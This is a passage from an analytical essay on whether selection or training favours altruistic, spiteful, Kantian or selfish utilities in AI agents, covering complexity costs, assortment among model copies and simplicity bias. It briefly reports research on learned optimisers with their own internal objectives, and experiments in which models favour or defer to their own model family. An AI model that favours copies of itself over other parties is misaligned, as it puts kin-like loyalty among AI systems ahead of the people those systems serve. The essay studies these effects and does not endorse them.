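A better defence is that the ratio of ε_P to ε_R means little. Most of the required ε_P comes from the 0.0014 that an agent can gain by tailoring its actions, about half a percent of the residents' payoff. The ratio is large because DiGiovanni and colleagues chose a tiny ε_R. If ε_R were 0.01, ε_P would have to exceed 0.0114, which is only 14% more than ε_R.

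The required ε_P also depends on the games. When one game has κ = 0.5 and the other κ = 0.001, a single weight fits both so well that the required ε_P is less than a ten-millionth above ε_R. It is highest when the games pull the weight in opposite directions.

Adding more games helps the general rule further. With six equally common games, κ ranging from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.2, and the total amount of play held fixed, the stable weight is 0.12. Fixed-action agents can save storage by using one action for several similar games, but even the best grouping fails once ε_P exceeds about 0.00013, less than a tenth of the level needed with two games. The small number of games in the simulations therefore makes the case for utility-maximising look weaker than it is, at least against fixed actions.

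### Rules that the model leaves out

The model lets agents either store a separate action for each game or apply one weight to all games. An agent could instead have several weights. With two games this makes no difference, because an agent with a weight for each game can do no better than one with a fixed action for each, and it also incurs ε_R. With the six games, however, an agent with a weight of about 0.26 for helpful games and −0.27 for harmful ones gains almost 0.0005 against residents with a single weight, and it stores only one extra number. Such an agent, altruistic in some games and spiteful in others, can therefore invade unless ε_P is above about 0.0005.

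A more serious problem is that a general rule need not involve any utility. Suppose an agent stores one number y and, in every game, plays

a = 1/(2 − yκ)

whoever its partner is. If y = 1.154, it plays exactly as agents with a weight of 0.154 play with one another. It has to recognise the game, but it doesn't have to find out what its partner values or compute a best response. If this saves anything at all, the argument from the single game applies again. These agents replace the altruists, and selection then moves y towards 1, until everyone plays selfishly in both games and the common payoff has fallen from 0.309 to 0.302.

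A cost for each stored action is therefore not enough to restore other-regarding utility. Optimising a utility must also have the lowest cost of any rule that works across the games. The formula works because these games differ in just one known number. In a more varied set of games, an agent might need to reason from the payoffs each time. Even then, it could save effort by assuming that every partner is like the residents instead of checking, which would also remove the response that makes altruism worthwhile.

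Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, studied a setting in which agents cannot store an action for each game, because no two games are the same. In each game, one player can pay a cost to benefit others, and the costs, benefits and number of options vary. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, has a weight on others that changes with experience:

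U_i = R_i + Σ_j B_ij R_j

Here R_i is the agent's own payoff, and B_ij is the probability it assigns to player j having the same utility function. B_ij starts at 0.5 and falls if j behaves selfishly, and the agent then stops valuing j's payoff. The agent also considers what j believed at the time, so it can tell a justified refusal to help from a selfish one.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had the Bayesian Reciprocator compete with egoists (α = 0) and full altruists (α = 1) in populations of 10. Egoists did best when each pair played fewer than three games together. With three or more, the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type. It also succeeded when pairs met only once, if enough other players observed the game. Players could not see each other's utilities directly, so the result does not rely on the strongest assumption of the commitment argument.

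This is good evidence that a general utility can win when games vary, but it favours a conditional weight over the constant one in DiGiovanni and colleagues' model. It also leaves out complexity costs, although the Bayesian Reciprocator has much more to compute than an agent with a constant weight. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that other simple utilities might evolve, such as aversion to inequity or exploitation. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations, the Bayesian Reciprocator also outperformed an agent that tried to keep payoffs equal.

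Playing many games does not by itself favour concern for others. In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) generated thousands of random games with two players and two actions, and compared the average payoffs of agents with four different utilities. Some agents valued their own payoff, some the sum of both payoffs (α = 1), and some their own payoff minus the opponent's (α = −1). The rest minimised regret, the gap between their payoff and what the best reply would have earned. Within each group, some agents treated the opponent's two actions as equally likely, while others had no definite belief and chose the action with the best worst case.

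The altruistic and competitive types died out. Agents that valued their own payoff and treated both actions as equally likely earned 6.63 on average against each other. Altruistic and competitive agents with the same belief averaged about 6.3 against them. Regret-minimisers did best overall. If agents lacked a definite belief even 1 percent of the time, minimising regret was the only stable utility.

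In Galeazzi and Franke's model, agents do not react to one another's utilities, so altruism cannot serve as a commitment. The model also includes only weights of 1 and −1, and has no complexity costs. Its results are therefore compatible with those of DiGiovanni and colleagues, but they show that selection across many games can favour a general utility that does not depend on others' payoffs.

A constant weight also doesn't ensure good outcomes across games. Wang and Wu consider mixtures of selfish utility and utility that counts both payoffs equally, which amount to a constant weight between 0 and 1. When agents can choose their partners, pure selfishness fails to sustain efficient play in some games, and these mixtures may also fail.

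Simplicity could also be modelled as something other than a cost. In André's *Evolutionary parsimony*, complex strategies carry no penalty but take longer to arise, because evolution always makes the simplest change that gives a strict advantage. A fixed-action agent that only matches an altruist's payoff would then have no advantage and could not spread, so existing altruists would be protected from it. But if the population started with fixed-action agents, a utility-maximiser would be a large change and a simpler improvement might come first, so altruists would be less likely to appear.

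DiGiovanni and colleagues also conjecture that, when there are many games, a high enough cost would keep out agents that use a secret handshake. As in the single game, the cost protects better against lone newcomers than against clusters. In the equal mix, two handshakers that play efficiently with each other earn 0.333 each, compared with 0.309 for the altruistic residents. If their strategy costs 0.001 more, they can take over once they make up about 4 percent of the population.

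### When one action is enough

If the games are similar enough, an agent needs neither a general utility nor a separate action for each game. Suppose that everyone plays the same action ā in both games. The best selfish replies are then

a_1 = (1 + κ_1 ā)/2 and a_2 = (1 + κ_2 ā)/2

An agent's payoff falls with the square of its distance from the best reply. The best single action is therefore the average of the two replies, weighted by how often each game occurs, and compared with using both replies it loses

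p(1 − p)(a_1 − a_2)²

An egoist that computes its best responses avoids this loss but incurs ε_R. Using one action for both games is therefore stable if the loss is smaller than both ε_R and the ε_P that a second action would incur.

This explains why DiGiovanni and colleagues found that a single fixed action won in some cases. When κ was −0.01 in one game and 0.001 in the other, the best replies differed by 0.0027, and the loss was 0.000002, a fifth of ε_R. If agents spent equal time in two such weak games, the values of κ would have to differ by about 0.025 before optimising was worth its cost.

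When κ was −0.5 in 0.005 percent of play and 0.5 in the rest, the best replies differed by 0.333, but the harmful game was so rare that the loss was only 0.000006. Optimising becomes worthwhile when the harmful game occurs more than about once in 11,000 games. Utility-maximisers won at the next share DiGiovanni and colleagues tried, 5 percent, which is far above this level.

The following outcomes hold when only the strategies in their model are available. The ε_P figures apply to games with κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5.

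| Case | Condition | What survives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single game | Any ε_R above zero | One fixed action | Selfish play |
| Near-identical games | Loss from using one action is below ε_R and ε_P | One fixed action for both games | Selfish play, suited to the average game |
| One game very rare | Loss from using one action is below ε_R and ε_P | One fixed action, close to the best for the common game | Selfish play, poorly suited to the rare game |
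| Cheap tailoring | ε_P below ε_R | A fixed action for each game | Selfish play |
| Moderately costly tailoring, equal mix | ε_P between ε_R and 0.0014 | Nothing permanently | Cycles between egoists and fixed actions |
| Costly tailoring, equal mix | ε_P above 0.0014 | One weight of 0.15 | Altruism in both games |
| Costly tailoring, 90% harmful games | ε_P above 0.00044 | One weight of −0.13 | Spite in both games |

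## The case that matching decides

The models so far pair agents at random, but copies of one AI model may meet each other all the time. This changes what selection favours, even if agents can't see each other's utilities.

The assortment, r, is the probability beyond chance that an agent meets its own type. A rare newcomer meets its own type with probability r and a resident with probability 1 − r, while residents almost always meet other residents. Under random pairing r is 0, and if each type meets only itself r is 1. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull 2012; final version 2013) calculates r for several human cases. It is 1/2 for full siblings who each inherit the type of one of their parents at random. If each school teaches its own business values, and graduates go into business with a former schoolmate a fifth of the time and with a random graduate otherwise, r is 1/5.

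### What if the other did as I do?

Write u(a, b) for an agent's payoff when it plays a and its partner plays b. Alger and Weibull prove that, with hidden utilities, selection favours an agent that maximises

(1 − r) u(a, b) + r u(a, a)

The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second is the payoff the agent would get if its partner acted the same way, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative. They call such an agent *homo moralis*, shortened below to "moral agent".

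In the proof, a newcomer that plays a among residents that play b faces b in a share 1 − r of its meetings and a in the rest, so its average payoff is exactly the expression above. If the residents' action already maximises this expression, a newcomer cannot earn more by playing anything else. If it does not, some other action earns more, and a newcomer committed to that action can invade. The proof does not require agents to recognise each other.

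In the externality game, the slope of the moral agent's utility is κ(1 − r)b + 2κra + m − 2a. Setting it to zero with a = b gives

a = m/(2 − κ(1 + r))

which is what a population with weight α = r would play. The table compares this, at r = 1/3, with egoism and with the weight α* that visible commitment supports.

| Externality κ | Outcome | Action of each | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Egoists | 0.667 | 0.444 |
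| 0.5 | Commitment (α* = 1/3) | 0.75 | 0.469 |
| 0.5 | Assortment (r = 1/3) | 0.75 | 0.469 |
| −0.5 | Egoists | 0.4 | 0.160 |
| −0.5 | Commitment (α* = −0.2) | 0.417 | 0.156 |
| −0.5 | Assortment (r = 1/3) | 0.375 | 0.164 |

The two mechanisms agree at κ = 0.5 because they shift the partners' average action by the same amount. Under commitment, when a newcomer plays a instead of the residents' b, its partner responds by playing b + ρ(a − b). Under assortment, nobody responds, but some partners are copies of the newcomer, so the partners' average action is b + r(a − b). The newcomer's payoff depends only on this average. At κ = 0.5, ρ and r are both 1/3, and even an invading egoist earns 0.4649 under either mechanism.

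At κ = −0.5, ρ is negative, but r is still 1/3 because it depends only on who meets whom. Assortment therefore produces restraint in the same game where commitment produced spite.

### What complexity costs do under assortment

If optimising lowers the residents' payoff by ε_R, selection still removes their utility but leaves their behaviour in place. As under random matching, agents that always play the residents' action, here 0.75, avoid this loss and replace them. But agents with lower fixed actions can no longer invade in turn. With r = 1/3, an agent fixed at 0.667 meets another like itself a third of the time and earns 0.463, less than the 0.469 earned by agents playing 0.75, so the population stays at 0.75. Alger and Weibull show more generally that as long as best responses are unique, selection on actions leads to the same behaviour as selection on hidden utilities.

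Assortment also makes it easier for a general utility to survive across many games. In the equal mix of games at κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5, the right weight is now r in both, so an agent gains nothing by tailoring a separate action to each game. The weight survives once ε_P exceeds ε_R, without the extra 0.0014 needed under random matching. The rule a = 1/(2 − yκ), which needs no utility, can still displace it if the rule is simpler to follow, but y then settles at 1 + r, whereas under random matching it returned to 1. This assumes that r is the same in every game.

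### Morality and altruism

An altruist cares about the other's payoff, which is a different motive from the moral agent's. When α = r, the two usually play the same action if each meets its own kind, but they can differ with other partners. In the externality game at κ = 0.5, with a weight of 1/3 and a partner that does nothing, the altruist plays 0.5, which is best for itself, because its action cannot help an idle partner. The moral agent plays 0.6, which lowers its own payoff by 0.01 without helping the partner.

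In the shared code library game, the altruist gives up more than the moral agent. With a weight of 0.5, an agent of either kind contributes 0.857 when matched with its own kind. If the partner contributes nothing, the altruist raises its contribution to 1.5 to make up the shortfall, while the moral agent raises its contribution only to 1.

The contrast is sharpest when two agents should do different things. Alger and Weibull discuss a game that Ariel Rubinstein suggested to them. In one version, if one player picks A and the other picks B, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both pick A, each gets 0.5, and if both pick B, neither gets anything. A fully moral agent (r = 1) looks for the choice that would be best if both made it, and picks A with probability 0.6. Against a partner that always picks A, it gets 0.7 on average and the partner gets 1.1. An egoist or a full altruist would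 pick B, getting 1 and giving the partner 2. The moral agent therefore leaves both sides worse off here, unless a coin toss first assigns the roles.

Developers can train the Kantian motive into a model directly, as *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does by fine-tuning language models. The paper points out that Kantian and altruistic motives lead to different offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses. An altruistic proposer offers half, while a Kantian one offers an unequal split and would accept any offer itself.

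A moderate r may not affect behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Alger and Weibull's formulas imply that a moral agent always defects if r is at most 1/4 and always cooperates if r is at least 2/3. Between those values, it cooperates with probability (4r − 1)/(1 + r), which is 2/3 at r = 1/2.

### Van Veelen's criticism

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, accept that assortment favours concern for others, but dispute that the concern takes this moral form. They consider a game in which each player gets four times the larger of two efforts, minus the square of its own effort. Two agents that search for a solution and both use the better one are in roughly this position. Only one needs to work, and a random signal determines which.

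Let r = 1/2. When two moral agents play, the one with the main role puts in an effort of 2, and the other still puts in 1 because it would be bad if both did nothing. The other agent's effort is wasted. Two altruists with α = 1/2 put in 3 and 0, respectively.

| Newcomer or resident | Among moral agents | Among altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agent | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Altruist | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Altruists do better in both populations, so they can invade and moral agents cannot. Without the signal, agents have to randomise, and the moral ones again do worse, earning 4.33 in a population of their own where altruists earn 5. Akdeniz and colleagues comment that evolution should stop agents from sacrificing real payoffs for hypothetical ones.

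They also found a gap in the original theorem. In a related game, moral residents earn 3.75, but a newcomer that randomises between two nearby effort levels earns 3.7512. They regard the gap as minor because restricting the shape of newcomers' utilities closes it.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) argue in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* that the main problem is the definition of stability. If a population has no equilibrium of the permitted kind, there are no payoffs to compare, and the definition counts the moral agent as stable by default. Letting agents randomise or take different roles can close this loophole. The moral utility can be extended to such cases in two ways. Under one, altruists invade as soon as they behave differently from moral agents. Under the other, nobody invades, but every equilibrium among moral agents is also an equilibrium among altruists.

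Moral agents have an advantage over altruists when payoffs depend on the smaller of the two efforts. Altruists can then get stuck at zero effort, where newcomers can invade them, but moral agents cannot get stuck there if r is positive.

Alger and Weibull (2022), in *Evolution and Kantian morality*, correct their related theorem from 2016. They acknowledge that their proof that other utilities are unstable assumed that equilibria exist, and they give conditions that guarantee this. In their counterexample, a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, one moral utility was both stable and unstable under the original wording. The correction does not address the comparison with altruists, so van Veelen's main objection stands. That objection concerns motive more than behaviour, and in the externality game the moral and altruistic motives lead to the same action. A weight of α = r is therefore a reasonable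 summary of what selection favours when utilities are hidden and matching is assortative.

### When agents choose their partners

Alger and Weibull take r as given, but an agent may be able to choose its partner. Wang and Wu model this by letting any two agents leave their partners if both would strictly gain from pairing with each other and agreeing on how to play. They prove that neither egoists nor agents that maximise the sum of both payoffs (α = 1) win in every game.

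Egoists fail when they can gain by cheating on an efficient agreement. Agents with α = 1 can instead be exploited, as in Rubinstein's game. The highest total payoff there is 3, when one agent plays A and the other plays B. An agent that cares only about the total is indifferent between getting 1 and getting 2, so an egoist can take the better role every time and its α = 1 partner has no reason to leave.

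Two kinds of agent avoid both problems. Wang and Wu call the first "morally constrained selfish". It puts efficient play first and, among efficient outcomes, prefers those that give it more. If it keeps getting 1, it leaves and finds another of its kind, and the two toss a coin for the roles, averaging 1.5 each. The second kind is "parochial efficient". It gets utility only from interactions with its own type, and within those it maximises the total.

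When types are hidden, agents must rely on public labels, which may not reveal a partner's type. A morally constrained agent hesitates to leave a bad match because an impostor might accept the same proposal and exploit it. A parochial agent loses nothing by leaving, since it places no value on what it gets from outsiders. In the stable outcomes, agents pair up only within labels, and parochial agents do at least as well as any rival. Of the two, only parochial agents keep their advantage when types are hidden.

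Partner choice can thus generate high assortment by itself, but the concern for others that it sustains extends only to the group. This result assumes that agents can change partners very easily. Other models let agents earn good partners. In one by Hopkins (2014), described in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, altruistic behaviour is a costly signal that attracts better matches.

Language models that play assigned characters choose partners in similar ways. In a simulation of moral evolution, *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) finds that agents of most types preferred to invite reciprocal or universally caring partners over selfish or family-centred ones, though the universally caring agents invited everybody. Family-centred agents invited universal carers less often than reciprocators, judging that such a partner might spend its time on others.

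### An early experiment with learning agents

Assortment made a large difference when Wang and colleagues evolved reward networks, the small networks that compute each agent's extra reward. They drew groups of five from their 50 agents and ran 500 games in parallel, each 1,000 steps long. The agents played either Cleanup, the game with the polluted water, or Harvest, in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back in a patch that the players have stripped. Players could also fine one another, which subtracted 1 from the punisher's reward and 50 from the target's.

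Without reward networks, groups ended up with a total reward of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what they get if everyone grabs apples as fast as possible. Wang and colleagues then tried several arrangements:

| Matching | Reward networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | One per agent, selected on that agent's reward | No better than the baseline in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
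| Cooperators with cooperators | None | No better than the baseline |
| Cooperators with cooperators | One per agent, selected on that agent's reward | Very high rewards |
| Random | One shared by the group, selected on the group's reward | About as high |

To match cooperators, they ranked agents by recent behaviour and grouped neighbours in the ranking. They ranked agents by time spent cleaning in Cleanup, and by how far an agent's reward fell below the group's average in Harvest. As the second row of the table shows, grouping cooperators achieved nothing until agents could also evolve a response to one another's rewards.

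The shared network is close to the case r = 1 because all five players in a group carry the same reward network. Its carriers' average reward is the group's total divided by five, so selecting the network on the group's total is the same as selecting it on its carriers' own results. Each agent's policy, which chooses its moves, still evolved on that agent's individual reward.

The evolved motives differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find others' rewards rewarding. The networks in Harvest had large weights of opposite sign, and Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there also had to keep others from taking too many apples. A single constant α would not capture this difference. The experiment also gave agents perfect knowledge of one another's rewards and a reliable measure of cooperativeness, so it does not test the claim that assortment works when everything is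 hidden.

### Copies and strangers

A company may run thousands of instances of one model that pass work to each other, while agents from different developers interact less often. As in the example of the schools, if a new version of a model interacts with its own copies in a share v of its interactions and with random agents in the rest, r equals v.

Alger and Weibull note that an individual with several kinds of interaction should evolve a separate weight for each, perhaps a high one in the family and a low one in the market. An AI agent that can tell copies of itself from other developers' systems should therefore give the copies a weight near 1 and the other systems a weight near 0. If it cannot tell them apart, it should give everyone the same intermediate weight.

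Suppose that half of an agent's meetings are with copies and κ = 0.5:

| Can agents recognise copies? | Action with copies | Action with strangers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.480 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.667 | 0.472 |

A newcomer that recognises copies earns 0.495 among residents that do not, so recognition spreads, but everyone ends up worse off. Agents no longer treat strangers well on the chance that they are copies, and the better treatment of copies does not make up for this loss.

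These predictions hold only if selection compares whole models. In self-play, one network often plays every role, and each training update improves one player's move while holding the other's fixed. In the externality game, such updates lead to 0.667, the egoists' action, even though the network plays only against itself.

Who competes with whom also matters. Akdeniz and colleagues stress that if agents compete for survival with their own kind as often as they play with them, the two effects cancel and selection favours selfishness. For populations that live in small groups, Alger and colleagues find that, besides the moral concern, competition within a group adds some spite towards its members and conflict between groups adds some altruism. Copies that compete with each other for places in the next generation may therefore be less kind to each other than a high r suggests.

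Recent experiments on language models partly fit the prediction. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that models' regard for one another is concentrated within model families. It builds on earlier evidence that models rate the outputs of their own family too highly. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models gave in to a majority 13.3 percent of the time when it had no stated identity and 16.4 percent of the time when it came from their own family. Ten of 12 models gave in more often to their own family, but the difference was not statistically significant, and conforming to a group does not show that a model would make a sacrifice for it.

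Favouritism may also disappear when agents have to give something up for it. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) placed 18 OpenAI and Claude models in small societies with arbitrary group labels. A label alone had a large effect only when agents lost nothing by giving points. Once they could keep the points, the effect collapsed in every model that had shown it. Agents did favour their group after watching its members favour each other, and a stranger's own record could override the label. This looks more like a response to observed behaviour than a fixed weight on one's own kind, although the groups did not consist of copies.

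*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that agents in mixed groups cooperate less when labels show them one another's model family.

Models from the same developer do not necessarily share a type, either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play one another. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's models cooperated between 69 and 72 percent of the time, while Google's ranged from 8 to 57 percent. A Google model that treated every other Google model as a copy of itself would often be wrong. None of these experiments selected models over generations based on their results, so a model's bias towards its own family could equally come from training data or from the familiar style of that family's messages.

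## Whether training charges for complexity as the model does

Whether fixed actions or a general utility survives depends on two penalties, ε_R for computing a best response and ε_P for each action or weight an agent stores. DiGiovanni and colleagues left a realistic cost function outside the scope of their paper. For an AI system, both penalties depend on how its developer trains it and on who pays to run it.

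They give three reasons for applying the model to AI. Reinforcement learning changes an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) in response to reward, much as selection changes a population in response to fitness. Developers commonly penalise complex policies during training. And neural networks tend towards simple functions even without such a penalty.

### Reinforcement learning as selection

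For the comparison with selection, DiGiovanni and colleagues cite Börgers and Sarin (1997), who studied a learner that keeps a probability for each action. Each time it acts, it makes the action it took more likely, in proportion to the payoff. If it takes action a and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1, it raises p_a, the probability of that action, by θu(1 − p_a) and lowers every other probability p_b by θu·p_b, where θ is a small step size. Averaged over all the actions the learner might take, the change in p_a is

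θ p_a (u_a − ū)

where u_a is the average payoff of action a and ū is the learner's average payoff overall. This is the replicator equation, the standard description of a population in which types with above-average payoffs grow. The learner's probabilities therefore change as the shares of a population would, although it is a single agent.

But the equation describes selection among actions, so a learner that follows it would settle on an action in the externality game without acquiring a utility. Training selects among utilities only if the same parameters produce behaviour in many situations, as they do in a neural network.

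Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one set of weights in the direction that improves the score, without comparing rivals or copying the winner. In the evolutionary models, a newcomer can start with a complete strategy, but gradient descent has to reach that strategy through small steps that mostly improve the score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this condition reachability. A network that always plays 0.667 might never become a utility-maximiser, because an incomplete procedure for finding best responses may not improve its score.

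Even without simpler rivals, gradient descent can remove abilities that an agent no longer uses. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks every network weight by a small fraction at each step, while training on the reward restores only the weights that affect it. Suppose that agents with a weight of 1/3 on others train only with one another and always play 0.75. Any network weights that serve only to respond to other actions then stop affecting the reward, so they decay. If they shrink by 0.001 percent per step, they halve about every 69,000 steps. The network would gradually turn from R(1/3) into B(0.75), the same change as in Proposition 2. In a real network, the same weights probably serve other purposes too, which would slow or prevent this.

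Developers select among copies around training when they compare versions of a model or prompt and keep the best. The evolutionary models describe this selection more closely than they describe gradient descent.

### The bias towards simple functions

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) gave networks random weights and recorded which function each network computed. The probability of getting a function fell exponentially with its complexity, measured by the compressed length of its description. Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis (2021) then found that gradient descent reaches a given function about as often as drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data.

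The 2019 experiment could hardly vary the strength of the bias, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they performed well. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the bias in one type of network by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They trained networks on half of the 128 inputs of a yes-or-no function and tested them on the rest. Networks with a weaker bias made many more errors when the function was simple, but all the networks did poorly when it was very complex.

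The bias toward simple functions has to be very strong to matter, because the number of possible functions doubles with each additional bit of complexity. In the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, yet most of the functions these networks produced were complex. These experiments used supervised learning, in which the network sees the correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that learn from reward.

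Explicit penalties seem to work in the same direction. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), keeping a network's weights small strongly biases it towards functions that a short program can compute. This makes an ordinary weight penalty a plausible counterpart of ε_P.

However, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cautions that a model's complexity depends on the language used to describe it, which affects the comparison between storing a weight and storing actions. DiGiovanni and colleagues count one parameter for a utility-maximiser, but a network also has to store the procedure that finds best responses. If this procedure takes 200 bits and each action or weight takes 10, a utility-maximiser needs 210 bits however many games it plays, and a list of separate actions becomes longer only at the 22nd game. With the two games in their simulations,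 a bias towards short descriptions would then favour the list.

### How much a stored habit costs

In the model, an agent incurs ε_P in every generation. The cost of describing a function is closer to a one-off charge, according to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They propose that a network trained on N examples tends towards the model with the smallest total of

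L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D is the number of extra bits per example that its errors add. With little data, L dominates and simple models win. With more data, a complex model becomes worthwhile if it predicts better.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as above or below 5. The colour of a digit was a simple but unreliable clue. In other versions, a watermark was a very reliable clue, but using it required memorising many patterns. Networks switched from simpler to more complex clues at close to the predicted amounts of data, and the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

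If storage works this way for agents, longer training weakens the case for a general utility. In the equal mix of games with κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5, an agent gains 0.0014 per game by tailoring its action to each game. If storing the second action had a one-off cost of 1 unit of payoff, the agent would recover it after about 700 games.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied a choice much like the one between a general rule and a list of habits. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on mixtures of D tasks. In one version, each task was an urn with its own proportions of several types of ball, and the network had to predict the next draw. It could either memorise the D urns and infer which one the draws came from, or use a general method to estimate any urn's proportions from the draws so far.

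In their theory, the log odds that a network memorises are

γN^(1−c) ΔL − ΔK

where ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training tasks, ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity, N is the amount of training, and γ and c are fitted constants. With one further constant inside ΔK, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well throughout training. They found that:

- More varied tasks favoured the general method.
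- Longer training favoured memorising, but the time until networks switched to it grew faster than the number of tasks.
- Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted penalty on complexity fell exponentially with width.

This is the best available evidence on the size of something like ε_P, although the tasks involved no other agents. It suggests that training does penalise complexity, but less in larger models, so a large model may easily store a separate habit for each kind of game. A greater variety of tasks can offset this. Wurgaft and colleagues note that with enough tasks, memorising and the general method may give nearly the same predictions, and the model might then never switch to memorising.

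### Storing a rule and running it

"Complexity" can mean the length of a strategy's description or the computing needed each time an agent uses it. Simplicity bias acts on description length, which resembles ε_P. Run-time computing, which users or developers pay for, resembles ε_R. A strategy can be simple in one sense and complex in the other. In Hubinger and colleagues' example of a long maze, a list of every turn is long but quick to follow, whereas a general maze-solving method has a short description but takes more computing to run.

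They use the example to explain when training will produce a learned optimiser, a network that itself searches for actions or plans that score well by some internal objective. R(α) is such an optimiser, and its objective includes a weight on others. In their simplified model, training has a fixed amount of effort P to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs a different policy. Building an optimiser that can do an amount x of search takes effort f(x), and what remains goes into separate heuristics. Each task then gets a total of

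(P − f(x))/N + x

Training divides the remaining effort among the heuristics, but the optimiser can apply all of its search to any task it faces. For example, if P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best amount of search for N kinds of task is N/2. Training then uses 1 percent of its effort on the optimiser when there are two kinds of task, and 25 percent when there are ten.

Hubinger and colleagues also hypothesise that penalising description length favours learned optimisers, while penalising running time disfavours them. Together with the evolutionary models, this suggests that training on varied tasks should favour a general utility, and that competition to reduce running costs should favour fixed habits. Nobody seems to have tested this inference for utilities that count other agents' payoffs. It also leaves open whether the favoured utility would be egoistic or altruistic, since egoists and altruists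 are both optimisers.

A penalty on weights is harder to separate from a penalty on computing within a single pass through a network, where each step of computing generally needs its own weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* reports that Jacot (2025) proved an equivalence between the size of a network's weights and the size of a binary circuit, which is a measure of computing. A weight penalty may therefore also discourage some computing. The two penalties are separate when a language model reasons at length, because it reuses the same weights for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes.

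### A market that charges for computing

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* shows what can happen when agents have to pay for their computing. Pilgrim, Krupenye, Mann and Biro set up populations of 20 agents. All the agents were built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

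Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. In one condition, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, they paid nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for each token they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the population. Claude replaced each one by rewriting the prompt of an agent drawn at random from the five most profitable.

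A neutral condition had no payments. Two agents, chosen at random, left in each round, and the replacements' prompts came from randomly chosen agents. This condition shows what rewriting prompts does without selection. With ten runs per condition, the averages were:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per agent, first round | Tokens per agent, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
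| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes without selection were not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewriting alone may make answers longer and more accurate. Selection on token use outweighed any such effect. By the last round, agents penalized for token use were far less accurate than those in the neutral condition and used less than half as many tokens. The fine raised accuracy significantly above the neutral level, but token use did not differ significantly between those two conditions.

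Prompts that told agents to work silently and quickly lasted longer. The agents could not have planned this, because they never learned the payment rules and received no feedback. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent.

This supports the part of the inference about running costs, because it shows that selection can replace reasoning with a quick habit when computing has a price. But the price was very high compared with ε_R in DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations. In the first round, an average agent spent 309 units to earn 100, a rate that would bankrupt it in its fifth round. Wrong answers also earned as much as right ones, so reasoning brought no benefit to offset the charge. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which both accuracy and token use affect what agents earn, which would show how large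 the charge has to be before agents give up useful reasoning.

The experiment did not test altruism, because the agents never met, traded or communicated, and they affected one another only through which prompts survived. But the experiment does show that a charge for one trait can remove another that depends on it. Accuracy collapsed because it was closely tied to token use (a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents). If an agent has to reason at length to work out what would help its partner, a charge for tokens could remove its helpfulness in the same way. But if the agent helps by habit and has to reason to exploit a partner, the charge could protect its helpfulness.

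### What pretraining has already paid for

When selection begins, a language model has already learned to predict huge amounts of human text, much of which concerns what people want and how they treat one another. Marty and colleagues suggest that such pretraining lowers the cost of complex solutions before fine-tuning starts, though they did not test this. If they are right, the model may already have the concepts and procedures needed for a general utility, and selection would only have to set how much weight the model gives to others.

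Some evidence comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. The model gave away 46 percent by default. They compared the model's internal activity under instructions to be generous or selfish, and found a direction in that activity that they could strengthen or reverse. Doing so also changed behaviour in four other settings. In one, a trust game, the model invested 16 percent of its money by default, 43 percent with the direction strengthened and 3 percent with it reversed.

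*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports a similar direction. Strengthening it raised average giving in the Dictator Game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, but attempts to suppress altruism had weaker and less consistent effects.

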